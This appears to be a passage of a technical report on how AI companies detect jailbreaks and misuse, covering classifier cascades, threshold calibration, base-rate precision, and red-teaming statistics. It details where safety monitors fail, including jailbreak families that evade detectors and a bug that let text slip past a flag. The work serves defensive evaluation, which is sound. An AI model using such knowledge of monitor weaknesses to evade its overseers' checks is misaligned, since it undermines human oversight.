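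Developers can reduce these false alarms by adding harmless examples to the reference set. When Feng and colleagues added 20 Swahili conversations, the Swahili false-positive rate fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall on the failures did not change. The formula for Mahalanobis distance explains why 20 examples can matter in such a large reference set.

If 40,000 reference conversations have a variance of only 0.01 in one direction, Swahili conversations that lie 10 units from the average in that direction are 10/√0.01 = 100 standard deviations away. Adding 20 of them to the reference set raises the variance by about 20 × 10²/40,000 = 0.05, to 0.06, and the distance falls to 10/√0.06, or about 41 standard deviations. More extreme examples would raise the variance more, so with 20 added, their distance in that direction cannot exceed √(40,000/20), or about 45 standard deviations, however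 far out they lie.

If 20 copies of an attack entered the reference set, the same arithmetic would make it look normal too, so somebody has to check that flagged conversations are harmless before adding them. The company has to repeat this for each unfamiliar language, file format or subject, and it learns which ones are missing only when users trigger alarms. The 20 examples were also machine translations from the same source as the test conversations, so real Swahili messages, with their slang and spelling mistakes, might require more than 20.

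### Training on more kinds of failure

A company could instead train its guard on a wider range of bad examples. Feng and colleagues tested this by training a guard on six of the seven held-out failures and measuring recall on the seventh, leaving out each failure in turn. Recall averaged 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the original guard with both anomaly scores.

Part of this improvement arises because two of the test sets involve deception about tools, so training on one helps with the other. Without those two sets, the average is 58.3% with the wider training and 54.3% with the anomaly scores. The remaining lead comes from scheming, where recall was 81.6% with the wider training and 51.4% with the anomaly scores. The anomaly scores did better on jailbreaks, at 70.0% compared with 61.2%.

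Feng and colleagues tested whether variety itself helps, beyond such similarities. They trained six guards, each with only one of the other failures added, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. This group did at least as well as the single broadly trained guard on jailbreaks, sycophancy and controlling behaviour, so the researchers concluded that variety does not reliably help. But each of the six guards could raise false alarms on 1% of harmless conversations, so the group's combined rate could reach 6%. The comparison therefore favours the group and probably understates the value of varied training.

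Recall on insecure code was still only 1.9% after training on the other six failures. Training on more types of failure works best when the new failure has something in common with the old ones, and a company cannot know beforehand whether it will.

### Writing rules and generating examples

Companies that rely on supervised classifiers need a way to produce varied training examples quickly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's method for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For example, explaining high-school chemistry was permitted, but acquiring restricted chemicals was not.

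A language model not trained to refuse harmful requests then wrote queries in each category, along with harmful and harmless responses. The researchers filtered out accidental refusals, translated and paraphrased the examples, and added versions disguised as known types of jailbreak. They also had a model invent new attacks. To reduce false alarms, they included a large pool of harmless text from contractors, as well as harmless examples close to the boundary, drawn from the constitution's permitted categories.

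Sharma and colleagues used these examples to train two language models, one to screen prompts and one to screen responses. The response classifier estimates after each token whether the complete response will be harmful, and the system stops the response as soon as the estimate exceeds a threshold. In one version, the score at each point is the highest estimate so far, which matches deployment, where a later low estimate cannot undo the decision to stop.

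In an automated test on jailbreaks kept out of the training data, the model with classifiers refused more than 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers increased the refusal rate on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

This method can cover a kind of attack before anyone has used it, if somebody thinks to describe it. Developers can also change what the classifier blocks by editing the rules and generating new data. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had rewritten the constitution for Claude Fable 5's biology classifier to specify harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. As a result, the system diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model. The work took several weeks and far more effort than adding 20 conversations to a reference set, but it taught the classifier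 distinctions that no anomaly score could provide.

### A cascade with a probe in front

Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 system became harder to evade when it switched to scoring whole exchanges, but it needed 50% more compute because a larger model had to check every response.

The researchers reduced the compute required by using a cascade. In the first version, a small language model screened every exchange and sent about 10% to a second model three times its size. If the larger model uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the first stage uses 0.33 units and the second adds 0.10 on average. The first stage therefore accounts for 77% of the 0.43 total, so reducing its compute would save the most.

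The final version uses a linear probe on Claude's own activations as its first stage, which adds almost no compute. Over a month of production traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so the average compute was about 0.055 units. That is roughly an eighth of the 0.43 units the earlier cascade used, which matches the reported reduction.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
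|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then language model | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses less than one-fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier. This comparison covers only the safeguards, which Anthropic estimates would add about 1% to the total compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. Part of the reduction comes from newer models and better software. Updating the second-stage classifier alone cut its compute to a third.

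A first stage can tolerate many false alarms because an alarm leads only to another check. Out of a million exchanges, the probe would escalate about 55,000, and the system would refuse about 500 of those. Used alone at the same threshold, the probe would have refused 5.5% of all traffic.

The second stage does not simply overrule the probe. The system combines both logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

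If the probe gives an exchange a score of 3 and the classifier gives it −2, the final score is 1.65 − 0.90 = 0.75. A strong probe signal can therefore lead to a refusal even when the classifier rates the exchange as mildly harmless.

Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the classifier ranked jailbreak attempts less similarly than two language-model classifiers did. Combining the probe with the classifier also reduced successful attacks much more than combining the two language-model classifiers. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that five similar guards were no better than one. But Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for these comparisons on the same attacks they used for testing, so the gains may be somewhat too high. OpenAI also tries to keep its safeguards from failing together. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it separately trains its classifiers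 and its models' refusals of dangerous biology requests to "decorrelate" them.

### Training a probe to judge unfinished responses

Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful response can begin exactly like a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the probe towards estimating a 50% chance of harm throughout the shared opening, even though nothing in it is harmful.

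Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training. The first smooths the scores by averaging the probe's logit, z, over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅)/16

Like the rolling average in the Gemini probes, this reduces false alarms from single odd tokens. In deployment, the system instead uses an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number between tokens.

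The second change gives more weight to errors at points where the probe's score is high. The weight for the error at token *t* is:

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The sum runs over all scored positions *s*, and τ controls how strongly training concentrates on the highest scores. The researchers used τ = 1. If the smoothed scores at three points in a response are −4, −4 and 3, the weights are about 0.1%, 0.1% and 99.8%.

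If the response is harmful, the probe receives almost no penalty for its low scores on the harmless opening. If the response is harmless, nearly all of the penalty comes from the false alarm at the third point. This suits live use, where a single high score is enough to interrupt a response.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used in training. Either change reduced the share of successful attacks, and making both reduced it most. A probe that used activations from every layer let through about 1.4% of attacks, while probes with fewer layers did worse. It performed almost as well as the classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but flagged more harmless scientific requests.

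### Comparing refusal rates

Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, based on the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% for their own version of the older design, and the new rate is about 32% lower than that.

The 0.38% baseline is the increase in refusals that classifiers for chemical weapons caused on Claude.ai, while the 0.073% baseline is the share of production traffic that a later version with a wider set of rules refused. The 0.073% figure is the better baseline for measuring how much the new design improved, since it comes from the same study as the other rates.

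By that measure, the final system also refuses more traffic than the two-model cascade it replaced, which refused 0.036%. However, the probe made the safeguards harder to defeat in red-teaming, and they now need much less compute. The refusal rates are only roughly comparable because the systems guarded different Claude models and their users may have asked different questions.

Newer systems' classifiers can trigger more often because companies choose to block more. According to Anthropic, the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.1 have a wide safety margin and still block some harmless requests. They trigger less often than those on Fable 5 did at launch, but more often than those on Claude Opus 5. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and acknowledged that they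 could also hinder harmless users.

### What laboratories run in production

No major laboratory has reported using a pure anomaly detector, trained only on normal traffic, to flag individual requests in production. Anthropic describes its live detection as a set of Claude models prompted or trained to recognise particular violations. OpenAI lists trained refusals, safety classifiers and offline detection among its safeguards for Astra. Google DeepMind trained the probes it developed for Gemini on labelled examples. The companies withhold some details to avoid helping attackers, so one of them could be running an anomaly detector without saying so.

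The closest publicly described system is Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), which groups similar conversations and summarises what people use Claude for. Anthropic has used it to look for "unknown unknowns" after launching new capabilities, and to find coordinated misuse that is invisible in any single conversation. Like an anomaly detector, it can find things nobody thought to label. But it gives analysts an overview of many conversations, not a decision about whether to stop a particular response.

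It is understandable that companies prefer supervised classifiers, because their policies often depend on differences that have little to do with how unusual a request is. The cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5, for example, should allow a user to fix a known flaw in a program but block the automatic creation of code that exploits it. Both requests may be equally familiar, but labelled examples can teach a classifier at least some of the difference. Anthropic notes that in some cases legitimate work differs from an attack only in its context, such as who is doing the work and with what permission.

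A company could still use an anomaly score to choose which exchanges to check more closely. In a cascade, a harmless Swahili message with a high score would go to a second classifier instead of being refused, so the user would notice at most a short delay. The cascade could also use a looser threshold, where the anomaly score helps more. Mahalanobis distance added 12 percentage points to recall at a 2% false-positive rate but only about one point at 0.5%. Feng and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and its success would depend on the second stage. A classifier trained on the same examples as the first guard would probably also accept the lie about the failed tool call. A reasoning model or a person with access to the tool's error message would be much more likely to catch it.

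## Setting the alarm threshold

A company also has to choose a threshold for whichever scores it uses. Companies usually set this threshold from harmless traffic alone, because they have plenty of it.

### Taking a quantile of harmless scores

The company scores a calibration set, a sample of harmless exchanges that it did not use to build the detector. It then sets the threshold at a quantile of those scores, so that only a chosen share, α, lies above it. With 999 exchanges in the set and an α of 1%, a new exchange raises an alarm if its score exceeds the tenth-highest score in the set.

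Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, applied this rule to filters for phishing emails. They express it as a conformal p-value, where n is the size of the calibration set:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

The detector raises an alarm when p is at most α. If six of the 999 harmless exchanges score at least as high as the new one, p is 7/1,000, or 0.7%, and the detector raises an alarm. If 14 do, p is 1.5% and the detector does not raise an alarm.

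The rule guarantees a limit on false alarms if new harmless exchanges come from the same source as the calibration set. A new harmless score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. Only the top ten places raise an alarm, so the chance of a false alarm is 1%, or less if some scores are tied. This limit holds for any detector, but the rule doesn't guarantee any level of recall. A detector that gave random scores would flag 1% of both harmless exchanges and attacks.

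The company also has to calibrate the threshold on the same unit it counts alarms for, whether that is a message or a whole run. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests monitors that score an AI agent's work message by message, and it counts any flag during a harmless run as a false positive. Since false alarms on single messages add up over a run, a company that wants to flag only 1% of harmless runs can take the highest score from each harmless run and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores.

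### Why most alarms can be false

Most of a detector's alarms may be false even when its false-positive rate is very low. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector catches half of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the others, which is close to the share of traffic that Anthropic's 2026 classifiers refused. Each day it raises 50 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so its precision is about 1%.

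With π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate, the general formula is:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The table keeps the same detector and threshold and changes only the number of harmful exchanges.

| Harmful exchanges in 10 million | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5,000 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 5,000 | 9.1% |
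| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,995 | 50.0% |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 4,950 | 91.0% |
| 5,000,000 | 2,500,000 | 2,500 | 99.9% |

The last row uses the even split common in benchmarks, so precision measured on a benchmark is a poor guide to precision in live use. Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 because it also depends on the share of harmful examples in the test. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict misbehaviour, instead uses the formula above to report precision at a stated base rate.

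In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) argued that software that watches computer networks for break-ins is limited mainly by its ability to suppress false alarms, rather than its ability to recognise attacks. He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, precision would be only 66% if the software caught every intrusive record, and 58% if it caught 70% of them. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, precision would be about 2% even at perfect recall.

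The same is true of the chatbot example. If the detector caught all 100 harmful exchanges instead of 50, precision would rise only from 1% to 2%. If it still caught only 50 but raised a tenth as many false alarms, precision would rise to 9%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 200,000.

Companies rarely publish base rates, but one review roughly shows how rare serious flags can be. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check the 133 million chats for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 as high risk, or about 1 in 111,000, and 757 of these came from Anthropic's own teams. Contractors are not typical users, and a flag does not prove harm. Still, the false-positive rate cannot have been higher than the flag rate, so a large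 model that reads everything can come close to the rate Axelsson asked for, though it is unknown how many harmful chats the model missed.

A precision of 1% may be acceptable if an alarm only sends the exchange to a second classifier, but not if it closes an account.

### How many harmless examples a low threshold needs

With n harmless examples in the calibration set, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). A detector set to flag 0.05% of harmless inputs can therefore never raise an alarm if the set has fewer than 1,999 examples. Exactly 1,999 is still too few, because the threshold then depends entirely on the highest score in the set.

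*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) explains how far the actual false-positive rate can stray from its target, α, when the threshold is set from n calibration scores. If the scores have no ties, the rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. Its standard deviation, as a fraction of the target, is roughly 1/√(nα), so keeping that fraction at 10% requires nα to be about 100.

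| Target false-positive rate | Fewest examples that allow an alarm | Examples for a 10% relative spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 10,000 |
| 0.05% | 1,999 | 200,000 |
| 0.005% | 19,999 | 2,000,000 |

The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets a company might have drawn, but each company has only one. With 1,999 calibration examples and a target of 0.05%, roughly one company in seven would get more than twice the false alarm rate it planned for. Bates and colleagues also offer a correction that makes the limit hold for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. The correction increases the p-values, so the detector needs stronger evidence to raise an alarm. With 1,000 examples, a p-value of 2.5% becomes about 3.8%.

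Bista and colleagues found similar variation with real emails. With a target of 1% and only 100 harmless emails for calibration, the false-positive rate averaged 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation fell to 0.2 percentage points. They recommend at least 1,000 examples, which is reasonable for a 1% target but far too few for 0.05%.

### Attacks in the calibration set

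Few companies can check 200,000 exchanges by hand, so a large calibration set will probably contain some attacks. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) shows that these attacks usually make a detector raise too few alarms. Attacks tend to have high scores, so they fill places near the top of the ranking and raise the threshold.

In a calibration set of 200,000 exchanges with a target false-positive rate of 0.05%, the threshold is the hundredth-highest score. If 40 of the top hundred are unnoticed attacks, only about 60 harmless exchanges reach the threshold, and the actual false-positive rate is about 0.03%. The threshold is then higher than one set from clean data, so the detector misses attacks that the lower threshold would have caught.

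Bashari and colleagues have people label the highest-scoring examples, then remove only the confirmed attacks. If the company deleted all the highest-scoring exchanges, it would lose some harmless ones too, making the threshold too low and pushing false alarms above the target. Their method can need as few as 50 labels, and in their experiments it let the detector catch more outliers without exceeding the target false-alarm rate.

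### Scores with too few values

A language model may use only a few round numbers when asked to rate how suspicious a message is. Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, for the probability that each email in a collection was phishing, and it gave only 11 different answers. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, gave 10, and a small classifier that the researchers trained for the task gave 1,176.

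Because the scores take so few values, thousands of emails have the same score, and a threshold has to put them all on the same side. The researchers tuned a threshold for Claude's scores to flag 1% of legitimate messages in one set of emails, but it flagged 4.0% in the test. Rescaling the scores could not help, because it does not separate tied emails. The conformal rule moved the threshold up a step, which cut the false-positive rate to 0.8% but also lowered recall from 93.8% to 87.5%.

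Recall fell much more with GPT-4o, from 88.7% to 56.4%, and the false-positive rate was only 0.1%, a tenth of what the target allowed. Averaging three ratings per email, with some randomness in the model's answers, produced 105 different scores. Recall then reached 73.2% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, but each email needed three model calls. A company that uses a language model as a detector may get better results by calculating the score from the model's token probabilities than by asking it for a number.

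### Curated prompts and real users

The guarantee depends on harmless live traffic resembling the calibration set. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when it does not. It compared four detectors that use a model's internal computations and a windowed perplexity filter on four open chat models and twelve families of published jailbreaks.

One of the internal detectors is a linear probe. Another, HiddenDetect, measures how closely a prompt's activations match a pattern associated with refusals. A third, GradSafe, compares a prompt's gradients, which indicate how training on the prompt would change the model, with those of known unsafe prompts. The fourth, MTK, tracks how a prompt's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who developed MTK, report in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via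 Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* that it caught 95% of jailbreaks at a 5% false-positive rate on Llama 2.

Tehabsim and colleagues set each threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied the same thresholds to harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which real users sent to a chatbot. The table gives the resulting false-positive rates.

| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
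|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

The false-alarm rates are high mainly because Dolly prompts score lower than real users' prompts. The thresholds came from only 200 Dolly prompts, but chance alone could explain rates only up to about 9%, and most are higher. MTK also raised fewer false alarms when the researchers calibrated it on equally small samples of ToxicChat. For MTK and the probe, Dolly prompts may score lower partly because other Dolly prompts were among the harmless examples used to build both.

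Results were similar on WildChat, the study's other collection of real conversations, where 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%. Thresholds set on one collection of real users' prompts worked better on the other, though not perfectly.

When the researchers set the thresholds on ToxicChat instead, false-positive rates were close to 5%, but the detectors caught fewer attacks. MTK's average detection rate on Llama 2 fell from 96.5% to 57.0%, and the linear probe's fell from 95.4% to 70.5%. The higher rates came from thresholds that flagged about a fifth of real users' harmless prompts.

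A detector's false-alarm rate can also rise when the type of text changes. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) set thresholds for prompt-injection detectors to flag 1% of harmless standalone prompts, then applied them to harmless emails and tables. ProtectAI v2 flagged 39.7% of the emails and tables, and the larger Prompt Guard 2 model flagged 14.5%.

The threshold can also end up too high. Biswas also prompted a language model to judge whether an input contained an injection, and set its threshold by the same rule. On one group of injections in documents, the model had an AUROC of 90.9%, but it missed 80.5% of the injections while flagging only 0.1% of harmless documents. Its scores separated the two well, so a lower threshold would have caught more attacks within the same 1% limit on false alarms.

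*SpecGuard* (2026) reports that a detector for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, scores normal inputs differently across conversation, mathematics, code and summarisation. Triggered inputs still stand out in all four. The paper recommends recalibrating the threshold on representative traffic instead of training a new detector for each use.

If the total variation distance between the calibration set and harmless live traffic is ε, the false-positive rate is at most α + ε, where α is the target rate. A small shift therefore matters little when the target is 5%, but when the target is 0.05%, a shift of 0.1 percentage points could triple the number of false alarms.

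### How a high AUROC can hide a near-total miss

AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that no company would use. Two detectors can both have an AUROC of 94% but behave very differently. Suppose the first gives every attack the same score, and 6% of harmless prompts score higher. The second gives 88% of attacks a higher score than any harmless prompt but cannot tell the remaining 12% from harmless prompts at all.

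| False-positive rate | Attacks caught by the first detector | Attacks caught by the second detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 88.1% |
| 5% | 0% | 88.6% |
| 7% | 100% | 88.8% |

Tehabsim and colleagues found a real case much like the first detector. On Llama 2, MTK had an AUROC of 94.2% for a family of jailbreaks labelled SAA, but it caught only 11.4% of these jailbreaks when the threshold was set on real users' prompts. If the scores of attacks and harmless prompts had followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC would have caught about 72%.

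The actual false-positive rate at this threshold was 5.4%. MTK caught every SAA prompt at a false-positive rate of 7.6%, which is 11 more false alarms among the 500 harmless test prompts, so a slightly different calibration sample could have changed the result considerably. The miss on Llama 3 was more stable, with an AUROC of 91.8% and a recall of 0.2%.

All the original SAA prompts contained the same request, so the researchers also built a version with 850 different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of these prompts on Llama 2 and 0.7% on Llama 3.

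Other detectors had similar gaps between AUROC and recall. In 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, AUROC was at least 85% but recall was below 20% on at least one sizeable attack family. Excluding SAA still left nine such combinations, mostly because of harmful requests in Zulu.

Moving the threshold can help in such cases, but it cannot fix scores that poorly separate attacks from harmless prompts. HiddenDetect's AUROC for SAA on Llama 3 was 9.0%, meaning harmless prompts nearly always scored higher than the attacks. *PIDS-Bench* similarly found no threshold that gave both an F1 of at least 95% and a false positive rate of at most 10% on difficult harmless prompts.

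### Detection at a 1% budget

With thresholds set to flag 1% of real users' harmless prompts, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. The table gives the results for Llama 3, averaged over the twelve families.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall, 5% budget | Recall, 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 96.2% | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| GradSafe | 94.7% | 64.6% | 20.0% |
| Linear probe | 93.8% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
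| HiddenDetect | 59.1% | 8.5% | 1.2% |
| Windowed perplexity | 59.5% | 23.3% | 16.0% |

MTK had the highest AUROC, but at the 1% budget it caught less than half as many attacks as the linear probe did. It caught barely more than the perplexity filter, whose AUROC was not much better than guessing. On Llama 2, the perplexity filter caught 17.1% of attacks and MTK caught 12.5%.

About half of the filter's average on Llama 3 comes from SAA alone. The filter caught all the SAA prompts at the 1% budget, while MTK caught none. The filter can therefore complement an internal detector.

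### Changing the reference set

A detector's reference prompts can matter as much as its threshold. MTK uses 1,600 of them, half harmless and half malicious. At each layer, it sorts them by distance from the new prompt and averages the ranks of the *k* nearest harmless ones. For example, if *k* is 3 and the nearest harmless prompts rank first, third and sixth among all 1,600, the average is 3.3. MTK learns how this average normally changes across layers for harmless prompts and gives unusual patterns a high score.

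Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious reference prompts with SAA-like examples, none of which appeared in the test. They then refitted the detector and reset its threshold at 5%. The table gives averages over three versions of the reference set.

| Model | SAA caught, before | SAA caught, after | Other families caught, before | Other families caught, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
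| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |

On Llama 3 and Vicuna, the new examples fixed the SAA detection problem but modestly reduced detection of the other families. On Mistral, they made every result worse. Two variants of the SAA-like examples also cut detection of the other families on Mistral, to 12.0% and 13.8%. A control that used 200 ordinary malicious prompts instead left SAA detection on Llama 3 at 0.2% and reduced detection of the other families on Mistral only to 41.7%.

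These side effects can occur because MTK flags any departure from the harmless pattern, not closeness to malicious examples. New reference prompts change the ranks for every input, including harmless ones, and the threshold changes with them. A developer who adds examples of a new attack therefore has to retest the detector on all the old attacks.

When Tehabsim and colleagues kept the test prompts fixed and changed only the random draw of reference prompts from the same sources, MTK's detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. The random seeds in MTK's published settings ranked first or second of 50 by average AUROC on every model. The researchers do not speculate about the reason, but they recommend reporting results for several draws.

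### How far the results apply

The four models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024. The attacks had all been published, and nobody had adapted them to evade the detectors, so a determined attacker would probably do better. Recall here is the share of attack prompts detected, whether or not the attacks would have worked. Two of the detectors were partly the researchers' own adaptations, so the study does not reliably rank the methods.

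Another weakness of the averages is that three of the twelve families contain fewer than 50 prompts but count as much as those with 500. The linear probe was also trained on 1,600 examples, far fewer than a large company could collect. The recall figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the probes that Anthropic or Google DeepMind use would perform. The threshold problem is more general, because Biswas also found it when testing different detectors on a different kind of attack.

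### What to report

Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the false-positive rate a detector actually reaches on traffic like the live service's, along with its recall for each attack family at the same threshold. AUROC can accompany these figures as a measure of ranking.

Measuring a detector's false-positive rate requires a large test set that is separate from the calibration set. If the detector raises no alarms on 500 harmless exchanges, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% would take about 6,000 harmless exchanges without an alarm.

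Recall for each attack family matters because an attacker can choose the one that works. MTK's recall on Llama 3 averages 74.2%, but it is 95.6% for one family and 0.2% for SAA. Each recall figure also needs a sample size. If a detector catches 40 of 50 prompts in a family, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 67% to 89%.

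## Testing what the detector misses

A recall figure predicts live performance only if the test attacks are about as unfamiliar to the detector as future attacks will be. Attackers will try attacks that nobody has collected yet. A developer can imitate these new attacks by withholding some known ones from the detector until the test.

### Building the test set

Suppose a company has collected 5,000 jailbreaks, and 600 of them are variants of one role-play story. If it puts a random fifth of the collection in the test set, about 120 of the variants end up there and 480 stay in the training set. The detector can then catch the 120 by recognising the story, and the company learns little about how the detector would handle a new story. Holding out whole families of related jailbreaks avoids this, because all 600 variants go on the same side of the split. One held-out family may happen to be easy,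 so the company should repeat the test with a different family left out each time, as Feng and colleagues did with their seven kinds of failure.

The developer should also split the data by date. It could, for example, train the detector on data through June, set the threshold on harmless traffic from July and test on August. The test then includes whatever changed after June, such as a new product feature or a jailbreak that spread on a forum in August. A date split is a weak test on its own, because old attacks keep circulating and most of the attacks in August may be familiar. Recall on attack families that first appeared after June is more informative.

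The harmless half of the test needs as much care. If a language makes up 0.1% of traffic, a random sample of 10,000 harmless exchanges contains about ten in that language. Even if none of them raises an alarm, the false-positive rate for its speakers could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The company therefore has to collect a few hundred harmless examples of each unusual kind, such as rare languages, specialist work in chemistry or security, and long documents. It should report a separate false-positive rate for each kind, because an average over all traffic would not reveal that the detector flags nearly everything in Swahili, for example.

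Long documents are easy to leave out of a test because they take a lot of compute to process. When Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe with other classifiers on recorded jailbreaks, they truncated every exchange at 20,000 tokens, so they didn't test them on inputs as long as the code repositories on which some of the Gemini probes failed.

### Paying people to attack the system

A fixed test set contains only attacks people have already thought of, so companies also pay people to find new ones. To test the first version of Anthropic's classifiers, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on nearly all harmful questions in a field. They focused on these because a non-expert would need reliable answers to many questions to carry out a complex harmful project.

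The participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions. A language model graded each answer against a list of points for that question, and an answer counted if it was at least half as detailed as one from a model without safeguards. Over an estimated 4,720 hours of work (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), nobody got all ten questions answered with one strategy. When the researchers required about as much detail as the model without safeguards gave, nobody got more than six answered.

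This red-teaming result comes from prototype classifiers that refused far more harmless requests than the later version, so the later version's refusal rate does not apply to them.

Paid attackers also test the software around the detector. In one participant's apparent universal jailbreak, the classifier flagged the harmful text, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the flag. A test that only recorded the classifier's scores would have counted this as a success for the defence.

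### What one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts proves

Cunningham and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on eight questions. They counted a serious vulnerability whenever an attack got more than five of the questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. The table shows the counts for four designs, with exact 95% Poisson intervals calculated from them.

| Design | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per thousand | 95% interval |
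|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade of two language models | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe, then language model | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

A Poisson distribution describes how many times a rare event is likely to occur when each attempt has the same small chance of success. If red-teamers found an average of 5.57 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, they would find one or none only 2.5% of the time. The upper end of the final system's interval is 5.57/198, or 0.028 per thousand attempts. With an average of 0.025, they would find at least one vulnerability 2.5% of the time, so the lower end is 0.025/198.

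The intervals for the oldest and newest designs overlap a great deal. Overlap alone doesn't rule out a real difference, so it is better to test the difference directly. The newest design received 198,000 of the 893,000 attempts on the two systems, or 22.2%. If both were equally hard to defeat, each of the 14 vulnerabilities would have had a 22.2% chance of turning up in the newest one. The chance that at most one of them did is:

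0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.15

So even if the newest system were no harder to defeat, a result this good would occur about 15% of the time. Its observed rate is 3.7 times lower, but the counts alone are not enough to show that it is harder to defeat. If red-teamers had found only one vulnerability after 300,000 attempts, that probability would have been just under 5%.

The evidence is somewhat better for scoring whole exchanges, which all three newer designs do. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and the same test against the oldest design gives about 4.5%. That figure should be treated with some caution because the three designs were pooled after the results were known.

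These calculations also understate the uncertainty, because the attempts are not independent. Red-teamers made the 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or about 114 an hour, so many were probably small variations on one idea or came from a script. A company learns much less from many variations on a bad idea than from the same number of different ideas.

### Hours, universal jailbreaks and changes between rounds

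Cunningham and colleagues also report how long the red-teamers said they took to find the successful attacks. The final system's only vulnerability took 30 hours to find, longer than the first vulnerability in any other system. But the fastest of thirteen discoveries will usually be faster than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally strong. The two-model cascade's vulnerabilities took 33 hours on average, slightly longer than the final system's one.

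Red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks for the oldest system, after an average of 27 hours each, and none for the final system. This difference isn't decisive, because at the old rate 198,000 attempts would produce only about 1.1 universal jailbreaks. By the same method as before, the chance that all four would turn up in the oldest system is 0.778⁴, or 37%.

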